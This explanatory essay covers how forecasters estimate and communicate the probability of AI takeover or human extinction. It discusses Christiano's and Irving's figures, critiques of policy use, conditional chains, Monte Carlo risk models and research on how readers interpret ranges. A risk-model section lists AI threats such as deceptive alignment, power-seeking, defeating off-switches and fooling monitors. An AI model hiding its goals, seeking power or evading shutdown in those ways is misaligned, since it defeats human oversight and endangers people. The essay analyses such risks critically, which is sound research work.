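Christiano gave a 22 percent probability of an AI takeover, a 20 percent probability that most humans die within 10 years of building powerful AI, and a 46 percent probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that period. The first two overlap only partly. He attributed 11 of the 20 points to a takeover and 9 to other causes, and he thought that many people might survive a takeover. A journalist could call any of the three his "probability of doom". Someone who saw them together might even report "20 to 46 percent", but that range would combine estimates of different outcomes rather than express uncertainty about one.

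Christiano described the figures as best guesses that communicate his beliefs, and told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure. He might answer the same question with 33 percent one day and 66 percent the next, usually without new evidence. That difference is larger than the difference between any two of his three estimates.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent in his Time essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), and adds, "I'm not claiming precision." He had explained the number to the British newspaper the Express, and Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* reports his remarks in Russian. Irving said that a few years ago he had settled on 10 to 90 percent and didn't feel well enough calibrated to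 narrow that range. He then decided that the honest thing was to take the middle.

An estimate of "50 percent" doesn't tell a reader whether the speaker knows a great deal and finds the case evenly balanced or, like Irving, thinks his models of the problem may be badly wrong. This difference doesn't matter for a bet on a single event if the weights on either side of the middle are equal.

Irving still uses the 10 and the 90, but to describe his own future opinion. He doesn't expect his estimate to fall below 10 percent or rise above 90 before humanity either survives or doesn't. A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, so 50 percent would fit a future in which new evidence is equally likely to move him to 10 or to 90. The range also means that he expects to remain unsure until the end. This is the main point of his essay, in which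 he argues that the basic disagreements about AI won't be settled in time and that governments should pause its development anyway.

### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on such numbers. They agree with the writer Scott Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. But they argue that nobody has good grounds for any particular probability of extinction from AI, and that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to explain its reasons to them.

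Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. The first is to count similar cases, but they see no useful reference class. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and none of these shows whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether humans could control it. The second is to calculate the risk from a theory, as with asteroids, but no such theory of technology and politics exists. The third is personal judgement, and participants' judgements in the tournament differed a hundredfold or more. The participants' written reasons contained few quantitative models and, in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, little beyond speculation that anyone might offer.

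A forecaster could also cite a good record on other questions as a reason for trust. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction is too unlike those questions, and that errors about rare events barely change ordinary scores. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the events' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the forecaster with the 1 percent floor is worse.

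That number assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck with the questions hides the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. The difference between their scores then averages ε³/3 per question, with a variance of about ε⁴/3, where ε is the 1 percent floor. About 8/ε², or 80,000, questions would give the better forecaster a 95 percent chance of coming out ahead. If a tester asked only about events with a true probability below 1 percent, about 800 questions would be enough. Testers can therefore detect a habit of overestimating rare events in a field with hundreds of such events. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for extinction, because someone would have to decide whether a record on 800 unlikely floods or bankruptcies is evidence of accuracy about AI.

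They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Their argument about scoring rules is weaker. They think an unsure forecaster has an incentive to report the high end of her range, because some rules impose an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens. Yet under such rules she does best by reporting the mean of her beliefs, as they acknowledge in a note. Someone who gives equal weight to one in a million and one in a hundred should report about one in two hundred, which is close to the high end but is also the probability that would make a bet fair.

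*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the 2026 republication of the essay, adds that forecasting with numbers is generally good and does not accuse forecasters of intending to mislead. Narayanan, who co-wrote it, advises LEAP. The essay is meant to help policymakers understand that these probabilities, unlike almost all others they encounter, do not come from a tested model or method. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, goes further. The Irish Times quotes her as saying that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless".

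Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense over a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. One reader of the original essay asked how they can be so sure about restrictions if nobody can estimate the risk, and suggested that a policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. The objection seems right about their confident claim against restrictions, but it doesn't weaken the case for policies that work across a range of risks.

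Defenders of explicit numbers can add that a government which refuses to state a probability still acts on one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster. An official who weighs expected costs and rejects the rule is acting as though the disaster has less than a 1 percent chance. Leaving that figure unstated only makes it harder for others to criticise. However, the official may have rejected the rule because she doubts that it would work, or because she thinks a state needs strong evidence before it limits what people may do. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the second view, placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. A better survey wouldn't settle this dispute, which is about who must justify themselves when nobody knows the odds.

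Some people argue that policymakers need to know only whether the probability of catastrophe exceeds some threshold, so it hardly matters whether the right figure is 5 or 16 percent. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive justifies urgent research and precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that with billions of lives at stake, even 1 percent could justify stopping AI development altogether, and that nobody can tell 1 percent from 0.01 percent. This is a strong objection to using one threshold for every policy, but a weaker one to cheap measures, because a research programme that costs a thousandth as much as a ban and removes the same share of the risk is worth its cost at a thousandth of the probability.

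A low estimate can also be a poor argument against regulation, because some forecasters assume that regulation is coming. Christiano gave a 15 percent probability to a takeover by AI systems that humans build, the largest part of his 22 percent. That estimate accounted for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent a takeover. Without those efforts, he said, the probability would be more like 50 percent.

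## Calculations built on judged inputs

Christiano gave his 22 percent as a direct judgement. Other forecasters divide a catastrophe into steps, judge the probability of each step and calculate the overall probability from those judgements. The result often has a decimal place and an interval, like a measurement, even if every input was an opinion.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls this work risk modelling and divides it into two parts. The analyst first maps the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, then estimates how likely and severe each pathway is. The paper argues that probabilities leave gaps if they aren't based on scenarios, and that scenarios can't guide a choice between costs and risks unless they come with probabilities.

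### Trees, chains and simulations

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a hatchery loses its young cod if the water stops flowing, which happens if the pump breaks, or if the mains power fails and the backup generator doesn't start. In a given year, the pump has a 2 percent chance of breaking and the mains has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the mains fails, the generator has a 20 percent chance of not starting. Losing power requires both failures, so we multiply their probabilities to get 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent. The water keeps flowing only if the pump works and the hatchery has power, so we subtract the chance of that from one. If pump and power failures are independent, the chance that the water stops is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4 percent. An event tree runs forwards, from the stopped water to outcomes such as losing one tank or all of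 them.

The manager might take all three inputs from maintenance logs, as the 1975 reactor study did for many of its steps. If she guesses the same three values instead, the tree still gives 4 percent.

A chain of conditional probabilities is a simpler model, in which the outcome requires every step to happen. The forecaster estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies the estimates. The best-known chain for AI is in a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He gave a 65 percent chance that people will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and act by 2070, an 80 percent chance that there will then be strong incentives to build them, and a 40 percent chance that making them safe will be much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. Those three multiply to about 21 percent, and three more steps reduced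 his probability of an existential catastrophe to about 5 percent. He later raised it to more than 10 percent.

Forecasters are rarely sure of such inputs, so some use Monte Carlo simulation to see how the uncertainty carries through:

1. The analyst gives each input a range, and decides how much weight each value in the range gets.
2. A computer draws one value at random for every input.
3. It combines the drawn values into one probability for the final event.
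4. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. The middle 90 percent of them form the reported interval.

Each run produces a probability. No run shows whether the event happens.

### Three steps to "70 to 90 percent"

The biologist could have reached her range by multiplying the probabilities of three steps. For the cod stock to collapse before the agreed date, trawling has to continue, the spawning fish have to become too few to replace themselves, and the stock has to fail to recover in time. Suppose she puts each step between 89 and 96.5 percent, given the steps before it. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.89³ = 0.705, and multiplying the high ends gives 0.965³ = 0.899, so her range is about 70 to 90 percent.

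If she simulates the chain, she has to decide whether the three inputs vary independently or together. Sampling them independently assumes that if she was too pessimistic about one step, she is no more likely to have been too pessimistic about the next. If her errors have a common cause, such as a gloomy temperament or one bad survey of the stock, all three inputs will tend to be too high or too low together. The table shows both extremes, with every value in each range equally likely.

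| How the inputs vary | Average chance of collapse | Middle 90 percent of results |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 79.8% | 74.5–85.2% |
| All together | 79.9% | 71.4–88.8% |

The average hardly changes whether the inputs are sampled independently or move together, so the choice makes almost no difference to a bet on this one stock. But the interval is about 11 points wide with independent sampling and 17 points wide when the inputs move together. A result below 71.4 percent comes up once in 20 runs when the inputs move together and about once in 1,800 when they are sampled independently, because three separate draws must then all be low.

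Adding detail makes this worse. If she splits the chain into twelve steps whose low ends still multiply to 70 percent and whose high ends still multiply to 90 percent, independent sampling gives an interval of about 77 to 82 percent, even though she knows no more about cod than before. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

### A simulated 12.8 percent

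A June 2026 preprint (a paper posted before peer review) used this method to estimate the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. After 1,000 simulation runs, the median was 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent. This is one example of such a model and has no special authority, but its inputs are published, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

The model has six threats, with two or three safeguards against each. Each threat has a probability of arising before any safeguard acts, and each safeguard has a probability of failing. For deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well while hiding other goals, the central values are a 20 percent chance that the threat arises and failure rates of 60, 50 and 45 percent for the safeguards. Multiplying these gives 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 2.7 percent, and the model adds up the results for all six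 threats. The last column of the table shows a recalculation with the same inputs, assuming that the safeguards against each threat fail together as often as their failure rates allow.

| Threat | Chance that it arises | Adds, if safeguards fail independently | Adds, if they fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | 2.7% | 9.0% |
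| Lock-in of the wrong values | 12% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Defeated off-switches | 14% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Total (before rounding) | | 12.4% | 37.7% |

The simulated median is slightly above 12.4 percent because several of the input ranges extend further up than down.

The interval from 11.3 to 14.4 percent reflects the spread in the ranges that the researchers chose and assumes that all 23 inputs vary independently. If every input instead sits at the same point in its range on each run, so that all are high or all are low, the 90 percent interval becomes 6.4 to 23.5 percent, more than five times as wide. In the preprint's own sensitivity test, setting just the six threat probabilities to their lowest values gave 8.2 percent and setting them to their highest gave 17.9 percent, both far outside the published interval.

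Links between the failures themselves are a separate problem from linked errors in the estimates, and they can change the central figure too. An AI system clever enough to fool the people monitoring it might well get past its safety training for the same reason. The reactor study had the same problem with its three control rods. Here, treating the failures as completely dependent instead of completely independent raises the total from 12.4 to 37.7 percent without changing any input. Both assumptions are equally extreme, and the truth is probably somewhere between them.

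The interval also leaves out threats that aren't in the model. A seventh threat of average size would add about two points, enough to push the median above the top of the interval.

The experts can also share errors. The appendix gives a source or a reason for each input, but many of the reasons are weak. The 60 percent failure rate for containment comes from accounts of a game in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. The appendix describes the 18 percent for power-seeking as "implied" by the AI Impacts survey's 5 percent median for extinction, though no calculation connects the two. If the experts' threat probabilities are all twice as high as they should be, the right answer is about 6.4 percent, and running the simulation a million times wouldn't reveal the error.

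The preprint cites its agreement with expert estimates as support for its results, but several of those estimates were among its inputs. It also reports that the safeguards avoid loss of control "in ~87% of simulations". This wording presents a degree of belief as a count of outcomes, when each of the 1,000 runs produced only a probability and none simulated an AI system that did or didn't escape.

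The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, describes it as the severity if control is lost, and concludes that mitigation mostly works. But under the formula in its methods section, the score already includes the roughly one-in-eight chance of losing control. Without that factor, the listed inputs give about 14, which exceeds the scale because the model adds up six consequences that can happen together. The score is low mostly because loss of control is unlikely in the model, so it is a poor measure of how bad that loss would be.

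The preprint does list independence among its assumptions. It also calls its estimates subjective and says the narrow interval reflects the model's consistency, but a reader who sees only "12.8% (90% CI: 11.3%–14.4%)" would not know any of this.

### Which average?

An essay entered in a 2022 contest on AI forecasts, run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic body, used simulation to argue that the risk is much lower than most people in the field believe. Its author asked 42 people, mostly readers of online forums where AI risk is a regular topic, for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain. The author then simulated 5,000 forecasts, each made by picking one person's answer at random for every step and multiplying the answers together. More than half of these forecasts were below 3 percent, and about one in twenty were 50 percent or higher. The essay's headline figure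 was 1.6 percent.

The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that proposed to "dissolve" the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. The blogger Scott Alexander explained their point with a coin. If heads means ten billion civilisations and tails means none, the average is five billion, but seeing none would not be surprising because there is a 50 percent chance that none exist.

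In a long chain of multiplied probabilities, one low estimate lowers the result more than one high estimate can raise it. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to about 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth step at 100 percent leaves that unchanged. So most of the simulated forecasts are near zero, and a few are very high. This part of the argument is sound, given the assumptions.

The 1.6 percent also depends on the choice of average. It is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n forecasts, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 forecasts was about 9.6 percent.

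Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 ships and wants to know how likely a given ship is to sink this year. Half have sound hulls and a 0.1 percent chance of sinking, half have faulty hulls and a 30 percent chance, and nobody can tell them apart.

- The arithmetic mean is (0.1 + 30) / 2 = 15.05 percent.
- The odds are 0.001 and 0.429. The square root of their product is 0.0207, which is a probability of 2.0 percent.

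The insurer should expect one sound ship and 300 faulty ones to sink, or 301 out of 2,000 (15.05 percent). If it based its premiums on 2.0 percent, it would collect enough to replace about 41. The same reasoning applies to a single ship picked at random, and to an event that can happen only once, such as the collapse of the biologist's one stock.

A reader of the essay made this objection in the comments, and it seems decisive against using 1.6 percent as betting odds. It also shows where the comparison with aliens fails. We can infer little from an average number of civilisations about whether any exist, whereas the essay averages probabilities of the event itself.

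Another commenter cited the statistician Jaime Sevilla, who recommends the geometric mean by default for combining several people's considered forecasts of one event, and says it beat the arithmetic mean in two large comparisons. But he recommends the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions exclude one another. The essay's simulated forecasts seem to fit this second case, because it describes them as worlds we might be living in, and we can live in only one.

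With equal weights, the average of 70 and 90 percent is 80 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 82 percent, so the choice of method hardly matters here. The two methods give very different results only when the estimates differ by large factors, as guesses about AI often do.

Mixing different people's answers also assumes that optimism about one step has nothing to do with optimism about the next. A commenter imagined one forecaster who gives 10 percent to each of six steps and another who gives 99 percent to each. Their own totals are one in a million and 94 percent, so the average is 47 percent. If a computer picks each step's answer from either of them at random, the average falls to 0.545⁶, or 2.6 percent, because it rarely picks the pessimist six times in a row. The essay's author acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", though he found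 only modest correlations in his survey. In reply to another comment he also multiplied each respondent's own answers. The survey can therefore support four different headlines:

| How the answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Some respondents skipped questions, which may account for a little of the difference between the rows.

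The author replied to his critics that the distribution matters more than any average, which is a fair point for anyone who can still investigate. The insurer would pay a good deal for an inspection that separates sound hulls from faulty ones, but couldn't tell from the average of 15.05 percent that the inspection was worth having. The author also admitted that his chain covers only one AI system. If each of twenty systems carried an independent 1.6 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 28 percent.

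### Tournament answers as yearly risks

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a 2026 panel of 35 people from various fields, compared 17 threats by the years of healthy life that could be lost to them. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that malicious use of AI could lead to the loss of about 10.4 billion healthy years by 2100, roughly the same as obesity. The "malicious use" category is broader than its name, since it also includes loss of control to AI systems that pursue their own goals, according to a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*.

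The estimates use the same unit but rest on different evidence. Researchers can count how many people are overweight and how many fall ill as a result. For AI, the Commission found "wide divergence" among forecasters and acknowledged that "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude" has happened. CNN calls the AI estimates theoretical for that reason.

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a web page that maps possible AI futures, says the Commission took some of those estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament. The page also says it follows the Commission in converting the tournament's answers to yearly risks. It spreads each answer evenly over 75 years, so the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100 becomes about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3 percent becomes about 1 in 2,500. Globaia compares these with a safety limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for an existing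 dam.

This is the constant-hazard formula applied earlier to cod. The forecasters gave one probability for one deadline, and whoever converts it to a yearly risk adds the assumption that the risk is the same every year. If the superforecasters thought that all of their 0.38 percent fell within a single decade, the yearly risk in that decade would be about 1 in 2,600, nearly four times the limit for the dam. Spreading the 0.38 percent evenly over the years to the deadline gives a yearly risk of half the limit.

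### What the models are good for

The criticisms of the 12.8 percent figure were possible only because the preprint listed its inputs. A reader who thinks the safeguards would fail together can change that assumption and see the total triple, which isn't possible when a colleague says only "about 13 percent."

Some conclusions also hold for every input value considered. The preprint compares its result with the one-in-a-million risk that some American and Canadian agencies treat as negligible. Even with every input at its lowest value, the model gives 4.3 percent, so the width of the interval does not affect that comparison. The comparison depends on the judgement that each threat has at least a 5 percent chance of arising, which critics can then dispute directly.

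Splitting a forecast into steps can show where people disagree. In the contest essay's survey, the 14 respondents who called themselves experts gave higher overall risks than the rest. Most of the difference came from whether people could stop a misbehaving AI system, which non-experts gave roughly even odds and experts about a one-in-four chance. Evidence on that step might bring the two groups closer, but more argument about how hard it is to make AI systems safe would do little, because they already largely agreed that it would be hard.

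Developers can also update a model as new data arrive. Touzet and colleagues want them to do this with test results and incidents, and to use methods that represent dependencies explicitly. They warn that a score on a capability test is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk. What an AI system can do in a test shows little about who would misuse it or whether the attempt would succeed.

A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, reported by TIME, combined such a test with expert judgement. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters for the yearly risk of a human-caused pandemic. Their average answer was 0.3 percent. The institute then asked them to suppose that AI could match a team of experts on a difficult test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and the average rose to 1.5 percent. Most didn't expect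 AI to surpass people on that test until after 2030. Researchers were already running the test, and in April 2025 they reported that leading AI systems had outperformed virologists with doctorates.

The test replaced one judged input with a measurement. Suppose a forecaster had given AI a 10 percent chance of passing by then, with a yearly risk of 1.5 percent if it passed and 0.3 percent if it didn't. Her overall figure would have been 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.42 percent. Once AI passed, her overall figure should have risen to 1.5 percent, by her own estimates.

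The fivefold increase is still an opinion, and it comes from people who had just misjudged AI progress by at least five years. The institute planned to survey the same experts again to see whether they would raise their estimates as much as they had said, but that would test only whether they are consistent. Pandemics are too rare to show soon whether the estimates are right, since the chance of ten years without a human-caused pandemic is 97 percent at the lower rate and 86 percent at the higher one.

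## How readers take a range, and how institutions report one

Most people see a figure like the pandemic panel's 1.5 percent in a news story or summary, without the tables and caveats that came with it. What they believe then depends on how they interpret a range or a word such as "likely". Psychologists have tested how people interpret both, and several institutions have written rules for how their own experts should use them.

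### Which number inside the range

*At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of how people think probability is spread between the two ends of a range. Participants' answers varied widely. Those who were good with numbers more often imagined something like a bell curve, with the middle most likely. Showing a best estimate beside the range also made people more likely to imagine a bell curve, and a simple graph made their answers more alike. It made little difference whether the range described a probability or an amount.

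*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two further studies in which people's worldviews and motives affected which values in a range they thought most likely. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for numeracy and reasoning ability, so it wasn't confined to people who struggle with numbers. It shrank when they made the correct interpretation clear.

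Readers can settle on different values within the same range, and this matters when a decision depends on a threshold inside it. For example, a biologist may put the chance that a port's cod fishery will collapse at 70 to 90 percent, when the port should close the fishery only if the chance is above 85 percent. A skipper who settles on 72 percent wants to keep fishing, and a conservationist who settles on 88 percent wants to close, yet both can cite the biologist's range. She can prevent some of this disagreement by giving her best estimate, if she has one. If she thinks no value in the range is better supported than another, she needs to say so.

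*Climate Scientists' Wide Prediction Intervals May Be More Likely but Are Perceived to Be Less Certain* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) found that people judged wide ranges to be less certain than narrow ones, even though a wide range is more likely to contain the true value. An expert who widens her range because she knows that most experts' ranges are too narrow may therefore seem to know less than a colleague who gives a narrow one.

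People also care whether a range comes from vagueness or from disagreement between experts. Two biologists might both answer "70 to 90 percent", or one might answer 70 and the other 90. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict Aversion*, found that people prefer the first situation and think less of sources that contradict each other. Viscusi (1997), in *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information*, found that people who receive two different risk estimates give too much weight to the higher one. A newspaper that merges two biologists' conflicting answers into one range therefore hides a disagreement that its readers would have responded to.

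### Reading "likely"

Experts often replace the numbers with words, and readers then have to guess the numbers. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

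Publishing definitions of probability terms isn't enough to make readers interpret them as intended. The IPCC has defined its terms in percentages for years. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports how 223 volunteers interpreted sentences from IPCC reports. Their readings differed significantly from the official definitions, even when they could look those up. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. Almost everywhere, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their readings closer to the definitions.

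A careless minority could account for some of that pull towards 50, though later work makes it doubtful that only a few readers go wrong. Readers who misjudge a term near the top of the scale have little room to err upward, so their errors lower the average. If nine readers in ten take "very likely" to mean 95 percent and the tenth takes it to mean 35, their average is 89 percent, just under the IPCC's minimum of 90.

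In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how 924 people interpreted the probability terms used in US intelligence. Without guidance, 32 percent of interpretations matched the official meaning. This rose to 66 percent when the numerical range appeared in brackets after the term. Putting the range in a pop-up note or a table one click away did not substantially improve agreement, which suggests that most readers won't look up a definition.

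Readers may not need words alongside numbers. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and both together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers worked better than words, and adding words to the numbers brought no further gain. Budescu and his co-authors recommend the combination, but their results don't contradict this finding, because they mainly show that words with numbers work better than words alone.

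### Trust and false confidence

Experts sometimes leave out a range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a fact about a subject such as immigration or global warming, accompanied by a numerical range, a verbal warning of uncertainty, or neither. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the warning was in words.

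Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) extended the test to COVID-19 statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Among 10,519 people in several countries, giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

Older work is less reassuring. *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (Johnson and Slovic, 1995) reports three studies, each with 180 to 272 people from Eugene, Oregon. Some participants took an agency's discussion of uncertainty as a sign of honesty, and some took it as a sign of incompetence. If the two reactions partly cancel out, a small average effect could hide larger effects on individuals.

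*Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) reports how a representative sample of Americans responded to predictions of sea-level rise. Giving the best and worst cases along with the prediction increased trust in the scientists, but giving only the worst case did not. The increase disappeared when the scientists added that nobody can quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable.

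Gustafson and Rice's 2020 review of such experiments suggests why results differ. Technical uncertainty, such as an error range, tends to do no harm or even to help, while disagreement among experts tends to reduce trust. Nearly all the reassuring evidence concerns technical uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues tested ranges around measured statistics. It is much less clear whether people would react as well to a range based on one person's judgment about an unprecedented event.

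*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which national security professionals decided whether to support risky actions after reading assessments in either words or numbers. Those who read numbers were less willing to support the actions and more interested in gathering further information. This is evidence against the worry that percentages give decision-makers false confidence.

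However, stating their own estimates as numbers made the professionals more overconfident, especially those who estimated poorly. So an agency that wants its analysts to use percentages has a reason to train and score them, but little reason to hide the percentages from the people they advise. The professionals studied were used to weighing risks, though, and newspaper readers may react differently.

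### What official scales call 70 to 90 percent

The IPCC's probability terms overlap. "Likely" means 66 to 100 percent and "very likely" means 90 to 100 percent, so an event with a 95 percent chance is both. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis, uses seven bands that meet at their ends. The UK's probability yardstick, which British intelligence analysts use, deliberately leaves gaps between its bands to discourage arguments over whether a judgement is just above or just below a boundary. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in the food chain, adapted the IPCC's scale and removed most of the overlap.

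| Scale | Terms that cover part of 70 to 90 percent | How the range fits |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | "Likely" (66–100%) | Wholly inside; 90 itself is also "very likely" |
| US Directive 203 | "Likely" or "probable" (55–80%); "very likely" or "highly probable" (80–95%) | Split in half |
| UK yardstick | "Likely" or "probable" (55–75%); "highly likely" (80–90%) | Split, with no term for 75 to 80 |
| EFSA | "Likely" (66–90%) | Wholly inside |

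None of the four tables has a band that runs from 70 to 90 percent, so an editor who got those numbers by looking up "likely" must have used a different table. Converting a numerical range into a word loses information. If an IPCC report describes the biologist's range as "likely", a reader who knows the definition will take it to mean 66 to 100 percent, a range that is 34 points wide instead of 20 and includes certainty.

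An American analyst's midpoint of 80 percent would fall exactly on the line between two terms, so either term would cut off half of her range. A British analyst could call 80 percent "highly likely" but would have no term for 78 percent.

The same word also means different things at different institutions. A 60 percent chance is "likely" in a US intelligence assessment but not in an IPCC report. Only probabilities from 66 to 75 percent are "likely" on all four scales. A minister who reads both climate and intelligence assessments has to keep this in mind or ask for the numbers.

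### Likelihood and confidence

Along with a probability, the IPCC and US intelligence agencies report a judgement of how good the evidence is. The chance of not rolling a one with a fair die is 83 percent, and nobody would expect further study to change it. The biologist's 80 percent is nearly the same, but it might rest on two seasons of poor data, and the next survey could change it a lot.

IPCC authors rate their confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how much the studies agree. Under the IPCC's guidance, this rating is not a probability. A finding with a likelihood term also has high or very high confidence unless the authors note otherwise, so a judgement about something with no precedent would often get a confidence rating but no likelihood.

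In the summary for policymakers of the 1.5°C report, the words "high confidence" follow the projected 70 to 90 percent decline in coral reefs. This phrase rates only the evidence and agreement behind the statement. A reader who has taken a statistics course might easily suppose instead that the scientists had calculated an interval with, say, a 95 percent chance of containing the true loss.

Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to prevent this sort of confusion. "We have high confidence that the stock will probably collapse" could mean that collapse is almost certain, or that the evidence for a probability of about 70 percent is excellent. Using two sentences separates the likelihood from the confidence: "The stock will probably collapse. We have high confidence in this judgement because it rests on thirty years of catch records."

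Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) think "confidence" is still too broad a term. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, they divide it into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information might change the estimate. In their experiments, each of the three separately affected how national security professionals judged a decision.

The last of the three directly affects whether to act now or wait. In the port example, a collapse costs $100 million, a closure costs $85 million, and the estimate is 80 percent. Without more information, the port does best to keep fishing, with an expected loss of $80 million. Suppose a survey would move the estimate to either 70 or 90 percent, with equal chances, and the port could still close in time. It would close only at 90 percent, and its average loss would fall to (70 + 85) / 2 = $77.5 million, so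 the survey would be worth $2.5 million. If the same 80 percent estimate rested on evidence so thin that the survey could move it to 60 or 100 percent, the average loss would fall to (60 + 85) / 2 = $72.5 million, and the survey would be worth $7.5 million.

Low confidence doesn't by itself justify lowering the probability. An official who hears a biologist say "80 percent, with low confidence" may lower the figure to 60. If the biologist had already allowed for her poor evidence when she chose 80, the official has counted the same weakness twice.

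EFSA puts more of this into the probability itself. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) tells assessors to do the following:

- define the question so precisely that someone could in principle establish the answer;
- list the sources of uncertainty, and express the combined effect of as many as they can as a probability or a range;
- describe separately any uncertainty that the figure leaves out;
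- use a structured procedure to draw judgements from experts, in proportion to what depends on the answer, and record the evidence and reasoning.

A bare "70 to 90 percent loss" would fail at the first step. The last step matters because EFSA accepts expert judgement as a legitimate basis for a probability, even without a count, as long as the record lets readers see that nothing was counted.

### "Greater than 10 percent" in the press

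No such rules bind researchers who post on social media, or the newspapers that quote them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His post passed 150 million views, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems behave as people intend), publicly agreed with him.

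The full text of Hubinger's post appears in Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Hubinger included his colleagues when he wrote "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but he gave no number. In the next sentence he gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), he called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how extinction might happen.

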